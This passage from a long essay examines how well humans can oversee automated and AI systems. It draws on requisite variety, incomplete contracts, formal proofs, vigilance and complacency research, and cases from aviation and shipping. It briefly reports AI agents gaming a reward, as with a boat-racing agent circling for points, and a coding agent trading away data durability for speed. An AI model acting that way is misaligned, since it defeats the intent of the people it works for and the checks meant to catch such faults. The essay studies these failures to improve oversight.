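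The calculation is too pessimistic because it treats the car as a complete unknown. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list on system safety, a researcher points out that nobody would develop such a vehicle without taking many precautions first. The researcher and colleagues therefore asked how much the driving adds to engineers' existing confidence. They found that strong claims are still hard to prove, and that confidence after a period of safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it. Good engineering can reduce the miles needed, but someone then has to justify the initial confidence by other means.

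### Requisite variety

In 1956 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, stated a general limit of this kind. His law of requisite variety concerns a regulator, a person or machine meant to keep a system's outcome steady despite disturbances. "Variety" means the number of different possibilities.

Suppose the regulator has *R* possible responses to *D* possible disturbances, and that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Each response can then produce a given outcome for at most one disturbance, so that outcome can occur for at most *R* disturbances. The regulator therefore cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below *D*/*R*, a limit Ashby summarized as "only variety can destroy variety". With 60 disturbances and 12 responses, there will be at least five outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, the regulator needs at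 least 60 responses.

Different causes often have the same outcome, which helps designers. In the chemical plant, a hot day, a warm ingredient and a weak pump all raise the vessel's temperature, and more cooling corrects all three. The engineer does not need to have foreseen each cause, as long as it affects the temperature reading and the valve can open far enough. Shutting the plant down is an even more general response. Bainbridge considered automatic shut-down the straightforward solution where stopping is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in flight cannot use it.

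The law matters most when disturbances that look alike need different responses. A faulty sensor and a vessel that really is too hot can produce the same reading, so a controller that can only adjust the cooling will get one of these cases wrong. An operator has more possible responses, such as taking a sample or sending someone to look, but has only two if they must choose between "continue" and "stop" within ten seconds.

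### Incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers study a similar problem in employment contracts. A complete contract would specify what a worker receives for every possible action in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists reasons why people seldom write one. They cannot think of everything, and writing terms for remote events may cost more than it is worth. A court may be unable to check some of the relevant facts. People may also leave a gap deliberately, expecting to renegotiate or let a court decide when they know more. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

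Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's actions during training, is incomplete for much the same reasons. In one example they mention, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to go round in circles hitting targets and never finished the race. They regard such gaps as routine and largely unavoidable.

The damage can be worse when one part of a job is much easier to measure than the rest. Economists have shown that strong rewards for the measurable part draw effort away from everything else. A teacher paid by test scores may spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. The database agent similarly sacrificed storage for speed, which is easy to measure.

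People cope with incomplete contracts because norms from outside the contract fill the gaps. Suppose a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and then someone puts a vase in its path. If its reward depends only on the boxes, it will knock the vase over. A worker whose contract mentions only boxes will walk around the vase, knowing that breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think AI systems need some way to consult such norms. They doubt that designers could simply write the norms in, because the right action depends on the situation. If the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, people might not care about the vase, unless it is sacred to the patients.

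Language models have since learned many of these norms from human writing, and one controlling the robot would probably avoid the vase. But a system may have the relevant common sense and still not act on it. The coding agent, for example, had presumably learned what databases are for.

Someone also needs the authority to decide what to do when the contract doesn't cover a situation. In the economic theory, that authority should go to the party whose unspecified decisions have more effect on the joint result, which is not necessarily the party who gives the orders.

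### From unforeseen events to human monitors

Designers cannot foresee everything, and people often give this as a reason to have a person watch the machine and handle whatever the designers missed. This reason holds only if the person can handle those situations.

An operator has a large advantage over the designer, because the designer has to prepare for 10^18 combinations and the operator has to deal only with the one that occurs. But an AI system that can reason about a new situation as it happens has the same advantage. The argument therefore supports having something adaptable on hand, but not necessarily a person. At the newspaper, having another AI agent in charge did not prevent the losses. A human manager would probably have refused to give away a games console, but one vending machine is weak evidence about supervisors in general.

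Operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse by cutting back the emergency cooling water, because an instrument seemed to show too much water and their training had warned them against overfilling. More than two hours into the accident, a supervisor who had just arrived thought of closing a second valve in line with one that had stuck open, which stopped the leak.

What designers don't know can also be missing from what operators learn and see. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault or teach people about unknown properties of a system. Instructors can teach only general strategies for such cases. Written procedures can't cover every possibility either, so employers expect operators to fill the gaps. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then "put them in the system to provide intelligence".

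Even an operator with good judgement needs information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on an economic distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out. An operator who has a stop button but cannot tell whether to press it has only formal authority. Wiener compared this to a patient whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense the position of his body. The next section covers the evidence on whether people notice surprises in the first place.

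### What a proof can rule out

For some kinds of failure, designers can do better than testing or waiting for an operator to step in, because a mathematical proof about a program can cover every possible input. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use) and, in the process, found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

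EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 small test programs built from these libraries. The proofs show that each program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Claude wrote the proofs in a few weeks, and a checking program called Rocq verified them.

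The proofs run to about a billion lines (Keles, 2026, *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*). Nobody has to read them, because Rocq rejects any step that does not follow, but people do have to examine what the proofs assume and exactly what they establish. These proofs assume a particular model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux, a fixed amount of memory, and programs that do one thing at a time. Under these assumptions, the result is much stronger than a bound of 3/*n*, because it rules out the specified failures entirely.

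It does not show that the libraries are free of other bugs, or even that they do their job, since a program that answered every request with a blank file would never crash. Keles therefore wants people to name the verified properties instead of calling software "formally verified".

Lean-zip, the compression program with the memory bug, shows both the strength and the limits of proofs. Ten AI agents wrote it, along with proofs in Lean, a language for both programs and mathematics. They proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original data. The programmer who tested lean-zip had a Claude agent attack it with about 105 million automated runs, which found no memory errors in the program's own code.

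The memory bug was in Lean's runtime, and every proof about a Lean program depends on the assumption that the runtime works correctly. The tests also showed that the program ran out of memory and crashed when given a tiny archive with a stated size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes). That fault was in the part that reads archives, about which nobody had proved anything. The theorem also does not require the program to make files smaller, which is something users want.

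*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is deciding what to prove and how to model the system. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying this, but the lean-zip bugs support the claim.

### What is left for human judgement

Tests and proofs compare a system with a specification, a statement of what it should do, so someone still has to notice when the specification is wrong. Wiener's bottle factory could follow its program perfectly, with every machine proven to meet its specification, and still ruin the owner. An operator who watched only the machinery would miss the warning signs, which would be in the warehouse and the sales figures.

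Much of this work can be done before the system runs. A developer could check what the database tests leave out. Tolmach and Klaus find that translating a program into formal terms exposes bugs because it forces both people and AI models to spell out their assumptions. An AI system could also find out whether the data has to survive a restart. It can often guess from what people usually want, but where owners want different things, it has to ask them.

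Some requirements are also much easier to state than others. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can define quite precisely what an engine should do, but there is no formula for a good seat. The closer software is to its users, the less of its quality a proof can cover, and the more of it someone has to judge by using the software.

People may also have to decide what to do when no specification applies. Suppose both cooling lines fail at the chemical plant, and the only way to stop the vessel from bursting is to release toxic fumes towards a nearby town. The plant's rules forbid both outcomes and do not rank them. Managers could settle some of these conflicts in advance, and should if there will be only seconds to act. In a case they did not anticipate, a computer may predict the spread of the fumes better than any operator, but someone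 would still have to decide how much danger to the town is acceptable to protect the people inside the plant.

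## How well people notice that automation has failed

People can use good judgement about a failure only once they have noticed it, and noticing takes several steps. Suppose a cooling line in the chemical plant is slowly clogging. The operator has to look at the right reading, recognise that the valve is open further than usual, decide that the fault is real and not a bad gauge, and then act or tell someone. An operator who gets through each step nine times out of ten will complete all four only about 66% of the time (0.9^4).

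Most experiments record only the participant's final response, such as whether they pressed a button. A participant who didn't press it may have been looking elsewhere, failed to recognise the signal, or seen something and doubted it. Much of the disagreement among researchers is about which of these happened.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, radar observers on British aircraft missed more signs of German submarines the longer they watched their screens. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and he built a simple laboratory version of the job. In this test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step every second, and had to report when it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, so only 1% of the movements were signals.

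Participants missed more skips after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement. Shalev calls the drop drastic, but *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a 1993 chapter from the US National Research Council, puts it at about 10%, followed by a slower decline over the rest of a two-hour session. In later experiments by other researchers, the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

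Bainbridge overstated this research in concluding that it is "humanly impossible" to watch for unlikely abnormalities for more than about half an hour. After a fall of 10%, people are still watching and catching signals. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe, 2025) similarly argues that people cannot sustain perfect attention, but a plant manager needs to know how far short of perfect an operator will fall.

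Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline, and found that a half-hour break restored performance completely. In one two-hour session, participants also waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Waiting for it made them perform worse overall, but they improved sharply when it arrived. The encouragement may have had little to do with this. Interruptions seem to help more than appeals to pay attention, since telling another group to be on high alert when an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone had no effect.

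### Why detection declines

Since the 1960s, researchers have used signal detection theory to separate the possible causes. It requires the hit rate *H*, which is the share of signals a person reports, and the false-alarm rate *F*, which is the share of non-signals they report as signals. Sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from non-signals, is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The criterion is how much evidence a person needs before reporting a signal.

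Suppose an observer's hit rate falls from 80% to 70%. The table gives three possible explanations.

| | Hits | False alarms | Measured *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 5% | 2.49 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 70% | 2.5% | 2.48 |
| Later, with less sensitivity | 70% | 5% | 2.17 |
| Later, not looking one-eighth of the time | 70% | 4.4% | 2.23 |

Counting only hits would show the same decline in all three cases. The last two are hard to tell apart even when false alarms are also counted, although an observer who sometimes looks away may see as well as before when looking.

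*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of attempts to settle whether people miss more signals over a long watch because they become less sensitive to them or because they adopt a stricter criterion for reporting them. In 1963, one pair of researchers found a stricter criterion and another pair found a loss of sensitivity. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity fell in most of them. Critics have since pointed out that many participants already make almost no false alarms. Their false-alarm rate can hardly fall, so a stricter criterion lowers only their hits, which looks like lost sensitivity. When researchers reanalysed one large study in a way that allowed for lapses of attention, they found evidence for lapses rather than lost sensitivity.

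Klein and Feltmate still think people may lose sensitivity in some situations, and they expect several causes to operate at once. Some theories attribute lapses in attention to exhausted mental resources, and others to mind-wandering. Jumping spiders show a similar decline, which caffeine reduces.

What an employer should do depends on why operators miss faults. If operators stop looking, breaks may help, but if they can't tell a fault from normal variation, they need a clearer display. If they have started to require stronger evidence before reporting a fault, that may not be a mistake. *Vigilance and Target Detection* suggests that participants expect too many signals at first and become more cautious as they learn how rare signals are.

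### Complacency

Mackworth's participants had nothing to do except watch. Most operators have other work, and they may check an automated system less often because it seems to be working well. Researchers call it complacency when operators check a system less often than its failure rate and the stakes warrant.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. For some participants, the system always caught the same share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, it switched between the high and low shares every ten minutes.

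After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching what it missed than those whose system varied. Some people in the constant group had a consistently poor system, so predictability may have mattered as much as quality. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whatever the system's reliability. This shows they could recognise the failures, and they probably missed them during the combined tasks because the steering and fuel tasks took their attention.

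Some researchers object that a missed failure does not by itself prove complacency, because it is sensible to look less often at something that seldom goes wrong. Suppose a warning stays on for two minutes and an operator with other urgent work looks once every ten minutes. The operator will miss 80% of the warnings, but looking that rarely may still be the best use of their time. Judging whether someone was complacent requires a standard for how often they should have looked, which depends on how likely a failure is, how much harm it would do, and what else needs attention.

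### The Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was, according to *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

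Lee and Seppelt explain in *Human Factors in Automation Design* that the ship had lost its satellite positioning signal and its navigation system had switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading. Small errors add up with this method, but the electronic chart still showed the ship on its intended course. The crew followed the chart for more than 24 hours. They did not act on signs from nearby boats, lights on the shore or a change in water colour that indicates shallows.

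In its *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the cruise line, the NTSB named the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system as part of the probable cause, along with a failing by the company. Lee and Seppelt put more weight on the design of the chart, which combined the navigation data into one clear picture without showing how good the data were.

The officers needed to compare the chart with something independent, such as the lights on the shore. Looking at the chart more often would not have helped, because it would have shown the same wrong position each time. The officers also had fewer chances to voice doubts than mariners who plot positions on paper. Lee and Seppelt note that those mariners check each other's work and discuss what they are unsure of.

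### Checking a machine that decides better

The officers could have checked the chart against the shore, but a monitor does not always have an independent source to check against. Bainbridge pointed out that if engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, take more factors into account and apply the criteria more precisely. The monitor then cannot check in real time whether the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge more generally whether its decisions seem acceptable.

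Even this general check can fail, because the operator may not be able to tell a mistake from an improvement. Suppose a program uses 200 sensor readings to set the flow of an ingredient, a task that was automated because operators did it badly. It chooses 47 litres a minute where an experienced operator would have chosen 40. The higher flow may be a mistake, or it may be the kind of improvement the company bought the program for. Always overruling the program in such cases would lose the company that benefit, while always accepting its choice would make the check pointless. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

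This argument works best when the only way to check a decision is to make it again. But many results are easier to check than to produce. Someone who could not have solved a crossword can still see whether the answers fit, and an operator can tell from a vessel's temperature whether the cooling works without retracing how the controller chose each valve setting. The operator may also know something the computer does not, such as that a sensor was damaged that morning. However, checking a result without redoing the work mostly catches results that look wrong, so a plausible mistake can get through.

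### One error in a thousand

Suppose a good reviewer checks the output of an AI system that makes one error per 1,000 outputs. The reviewer flags 90% of the errors and only 5% of the correct outputs. Out of 100,000 outputs, 100 contain errors, and the reviewer flags 90 of them, along with 4,995 of the 99,900 correct outputs. Only 90 of the 5,085 flags, or about 1.8%, mark actual errors.

The flags become less reliable as the system improves, even if the reviewer's ability stays the same.

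| Error rate | Flags that are right | False flags for each real error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 0.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 5.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 56 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.18% | 556 |

Reducing false flags raises the share of flags that are right much more than catching the last few errors does. When one output in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who caught every error would be right in only 2% of their flags. If the reviewer instead flagged only 0.5% of correct outputs, 15% of their flags would be right.

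The review still reduces errors. Only about one in 9,500 of the outputs the reviewer passes contains an error, compared with one in 1,000 before the review. But someone has to investigate 56 false flags for every real error caught, which may or may not be worthwhile.

A reviewer who has raised 50 doubts and been wrong each time may well keep the next one to themselves. *Vigilance and Target Detection* explains that how much evidence a person needs before reporting a problem depends partly on the consequences they expect from being right or wrong. An operator whose manager complains about every unnecessary shutdown will therefore want more evidence before calling for a shutdown, and will miss more real faults.

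### Silent defects in AI-written code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent on six short Python programming tasks. The study was designed to give each person two correct programs, two with a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and two with a "silent" defect that the checks missed. The researchers told participants in advance that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that a program met every requirement.

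One program had to calculate what gym members owed, but it ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero, but running the example supplied with the task might not.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects that had a usable result. The rate was 75% for the ignored refunds but only 8% for a program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes, so the overall figure depends heavily on the choice of defects.

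Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether a program was correct. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect but not the other rated their thoroughness almost a point higher, on average, for the one they fixed.

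More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1%, and even advanced programmers only 57.1%, though there were just six beginners and seven advanced programmers. This fits Bainbridge's argument, since people who could not easily have written the program were worse at checking it. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

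The researchers also traced how far participants got with each silent defect.

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Looked for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In most of the failures, participants had done some extra checking. The largest group had no specific idea of what might be wrong and did things like rerun an existing example or ask the agent to check its own work. The rarity of defects cannot explain these failures, because about a third of the programs had a silent defect. People might do worse in ordinary work, where defects may be much rarer, although they would also know their own programs better and have more to lose.

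One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes, so they did not seem worth as much effort. Checking less may be reasonable in that case, but someone who does so deliberately should be less sure of the result, yet most people who missed a defect were confident.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Fixing a defect itself takes time, so this difference does not prove that taking longer helps. People also spent a smaller share of their time typing when they fixed the defect, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish people who fixed the defect from those who did not, so it may be hard to build a device that warns people when they are not checking properly.

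The visible failures are weak evidence of how well people notice faults, because a comment pointed out the fault and participants had to get the checks to pass before moving on. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. A failure may make people more careful only until they see the next correct program. But those 11 cases came from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

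### Alarms and obvious failures

An alarm can alert people to a failure so that they don't have to watch for it. Bainbridge wanted audible alarms for rare events, and *Vigilance and Target Detection* supports this. People generally detect sounds more reliably than visual signals over long periods, and they do best when they can both see and hear the same signal.

Alarms can also fail, and an operator is unlikely to notice that one has stopped working if it has been silent for months. Bainbridge suggested that some systems might need "alarms on alarms". But too many flashing lights will confuse people, and false alarms lead them to ignore real ones. Parasuraman and Riley blame this partly on designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. The figures for the reviewer also apply to an alarm that catches 90% of faults and goes off in 5% of normal cases.

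Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". A good controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. As the cooling line clogs, the controller opens the valve further and the temperature stays at 80 °C, so the operator sees nothing wrong until the valve is fully open. A second alarm on the valve's position would reveal the problem much earlier.

A system can make a failure obvious without stopping. On the Royal Majesty, an estimated position was probably better than none, but a loud and persistent warning could have alerted the officers that the position was now only an estimate. But a system can warn only about the failures it detects. The silent defects in the programming study passed every automatic check, so they triggered no warning.

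### Changes in the work

Breaks are the best-supported way to reduce the vigilance decrement, but someone else has to watch during them. Feedback on performance also helped in Mackworth's experiments. The flight simulator results suggest that people stay more alert when a system's reliability changes, but that is not a good reason to make a system worse half the time.

A more practical idea is adaptive automation, which shifts work between person and machine as conditions change. *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, describes it as a proposal for keeping the benefits of automation while reducing its drawbacks. Taking over a task from time to time would also give operators practice. But every shift could confuse people about who is doing what, and the extra work can distract them from monitoring, as it probably did in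 the simulator.

Giving operators a task doesn't necessarily make them think about what they see. Plants traditionally required them to keep a log of readings, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

### Displays of intent

A monitor can detect a deviation more easily if the display shows what the system is supposed to be doing. If the correct temperature changes every few minutes, for example, the screen could show the current target and acceptable range beside the actual reading. Bainbridge objected that operators will not watch such a display if failures are very rare, and that a computer that can display the acceptable range could also compare the reading with it and sound an alarm.

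Where people must check individual decisions, Bainbridge thought the computer should make them using methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. This loses some of the benefit of automating. Checking also takes effort. She cites a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

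For coding agents, Dissanayake and colleagues suggest showing users what a passed check establishes and which requirements remain untested. They did not test this, but it addresses the most common failure in their study, in which people checked without knowing what to look for. Its value would depend on where the list of requirements came from, because an agent that had misunderstood the task might leave out the requirement it had broken.

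### Planted errors

An employer can also plant known errors to see whether monitors catch them. People who train with frequent signals detect more of them later, even when they become rare, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*. In the programming study, participants saw the results of their first three programs before starting the next three. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%, while their confidence hardly changed. The improvement may have come from the feedback or from practice.

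Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. This is less of a problem if the people monitoring it know that some errors are tests and learn which ones soon after responding. The employer also has to make sure that no test error reaches a customer or a running plant.

Planted errors make a reviewer's work feel more worthwhile, but they don't make flags on real outputs more reliable. Suppose an employer plants enough errors to raise the error rate from one in 1,000 to 20 in 1,000. About 27% of the reviewer's flags are then correct, but nearly all of those are on planted errors. Among flags on real outputs, the share that are correct is still only about 1.8%.

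The tests measure what share of planted errors a reviewer catches. The same share is hard to measure for real errors because nobody knows how many went unnoticed. But if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, the tests will overestimate how well the reviewer catches real errors. In the programming study, planting only the refund error would have given a detection rate of 75%, while planting only the error with back-to-back classes would have given 8%.

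## Taking over from automation and keeping the skill to do so

To correct a fault after noticing it, an operator has to know what the process is currently doing, find the cause and carry out a practised response, all in the time available. Suppose the alarm in the chemical plant sounds at 85 °C, the temperature is rising by 2 °C a minute, and the reaction will run out of control at 95 °C. The operator has five minutes. If it takes two minutes to catch up on what the plant has been doing, two to find the cause and two to correct it, the operator will be a minute late even without making a mistake.

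### What an operator needs

Bainbridge reported that operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. By the time they took over, they had worked out where it was heading and what they might soon have to do about it. Someone who takes over from an automatic controller after an alarm has no such time to prepare, and if they have to act quickly, they act on very little information.

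To diagnose a problem, operators also use what they already know about how the plant behaves. They recall this knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they gain it mainly by trying things and seeing what happens, so classroom lessons are a poor substitute. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills.

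Operators also need practice controlling the process by hand. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while beginners overshoot and overcorrect, so the process swings around the target. This skill fades without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching an automatic controller may adjust a valve like a beginner. If the temperature then swings, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their own last adjustment was too large.

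Automation can also take away useful cues. Lee and Seppelt describe paper mills where automation moved operators from the factory floor to a control room, away from the vibrations, sounds and smells that many of them had relied on.

Operators in a plant with frequent alarms practise these skills in their ordinary work, but where they rarely have to step in, their employer has to provide the practice separately. Bainbridge therefore concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. According to Lee and Seppelt, employers often invest less instead, because the remaining tasks look easy. Lee and Seppelt also criticise a US Coast Guard exam for radar operators in which 75% of the questions tested skills that newer equipment had automated. By Bainbridge's argument, some of those questions might be worth keeping, since operators may need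 the old skills if the equipment fails.

### Situation awareness and the degree of automation

Situation awareness is an operator's knowledge of the state of a process, what it means and where it is heading. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris tested how automation affects it. Participants did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and kept varying amounts of control. When the expert system failed, lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. Unlike participants in the flight simulator experiment on complacency, these participants had no second task to distract them. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from working out the answer to passively receiving it.

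A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, including that one, to see what happens as a machine takes over more of a task. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment from least to most automated, ranked them again by results, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no relation and −1 for opposite rankings.

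| As automation increased | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to help while it worked and to hurt after it failed. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance, and situation awareness fell in only five of the 11 experiments that examined it. Rankings also omit how much better or worse people did, so the figures cannot show whether the everyday gains outweigh the losses in a rare failure.

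The trade-off looked much sharper in six experiments comparing a machine that only analysed information with one that also chose what to do. Tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, but the second figure is uncertain because only two of the six experiments tested a return to manual work. If the pattern is real, a display that predicts the temperature harms the operator's readiness less than a program that picks the valve setting, because the operator still practises making the decision.

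Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results predict what happens in a real control room. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and would rather draw design principles from research in complex settings. In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students. They had no skill built up over years to lose, so their results are better evidence about losing track of a situation than about losing an ability.

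### Which skills pilots lose

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested far more experienced people. They put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who had flown 17,844 hours on average, in a full simulator and switched off different parts of the automation.

The pilots could still fly by hand. During arrival, they missed 2% of their assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet with the autopilot on and 10% with it off, a difference that was not statistically significant. But only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make, turned off.

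The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight without the navigation computer. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot who cannot see the runway must abandon the landing, six failed to fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a serious error. Nearly all of them could still operate the older navigation radios, so they struggled more with checking the chart, working out where they were and deciding what came next than with remembering procedures.

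The researchers then secretly disabled the system that alerts pilots to instrument failures, and made instruments fail. Nearly every pilot remarked that something was wrong. But when the altimeter was faulty, only 11 of the 16 checked it against the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 left their assigned altitude.

In the hardest test, all the airspeed readings were wrong. Every pilot noticed, but 15 of the 16 still let the aircraft get close to a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The control column shakes to warn that a stall is near. At the first warning, 14 pilots correctly lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots got between four and 13 warnings.

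Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument failures in their regular training did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. But one group had only seven pilots and the other nine, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session also triggered more stall warnings (a correlation of 0.76). Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that people who stop following the flight when the automation is on lose the ability to sort out problems. But some people may both daydream more and cope worse with surprises, whatever equipment they fly. Nobody had tested the same pilots before they got used to automation, so the researchers could measure only the pilots' current skills and had to infer what they had lost.

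### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 the crew of Air France flight 447 met the same failure at night over the Atlantic. Their Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. The captain had just gone to rest, leaving two copilots in charge, who had warned the cabin crew to expect turbulence. The final report by the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, lists the events to the second.

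| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects. The copilot on the right takes the controls and pulls the nose up. The speed on the left display drops from about 275 knots to 60. |
| 2:10:16 | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds. The nose rises to 11 degrees and the aircraft climbs. |
| 2:10:36 | The left speed display is correct again. After his colleague tells him several times to descend, the pilot flying has lowered the nose a little. |
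| 2:10:51 | The stall warning sounds and continues for 54 seconds. The pilot flying selects full thrust and pulls the nose up again. The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet. |
| 2:11:37 | The other copilot takes control. The first takes it back almost at once, without saying so. |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. Within seconds the speed readings fail again and the stall warning stops. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
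| About 2:12:17 | The pilot flying lowers the nose. The speed readings return, and so does the stall warning. |
| 2:14:28 | The recording ends. |

Everyone aboard died, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

The emergency began with a loss of airspeed data, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). But the left display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and all three speed displays agreed about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. The readings failed again after the aircraft stalled. Better probes might have prevented the emergency, and AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* adds that authorities knew the probes could ice up but had not made airlines replace them.

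Surprise probably explains much of what the crew did in the first minute. The pilot flying pulled the nose up within seconds, before anyone had said what was wrong, and his colleague read out the warning messages in a disorganised way. The pilots in the Boeing simulator mostly lowered the nose when the stall warning came, but they knew they were being graded and that something would go wrong.

The warnings then made a correct diagnosis harder. The stall warning stopped while the stall was at its worst and started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. Anyone judging their actions by the alarm would have learned to keep the nose up. We can't tell from the recordings whether he reasoned this way, but he had already pulled the nose up through most of the 54 seconds when the warning was working properly.

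All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the 2008–09 season, the two copilots about four and six months before the accident. But according to AVweb, they had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speeds, so the exercise evidently did not prepare them for this situation.

Ordinary work had given the pilots little practice at flying by hand either. In the previous six months, the pilot flying had logged 368 flight hours, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings. If he flew by hand for ten minutes during each take-off and landing, he had less than six hours of manual practice, probably none of it at cruising altitude.

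### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Much of the recent evidence on whether AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that may turn into cancer).

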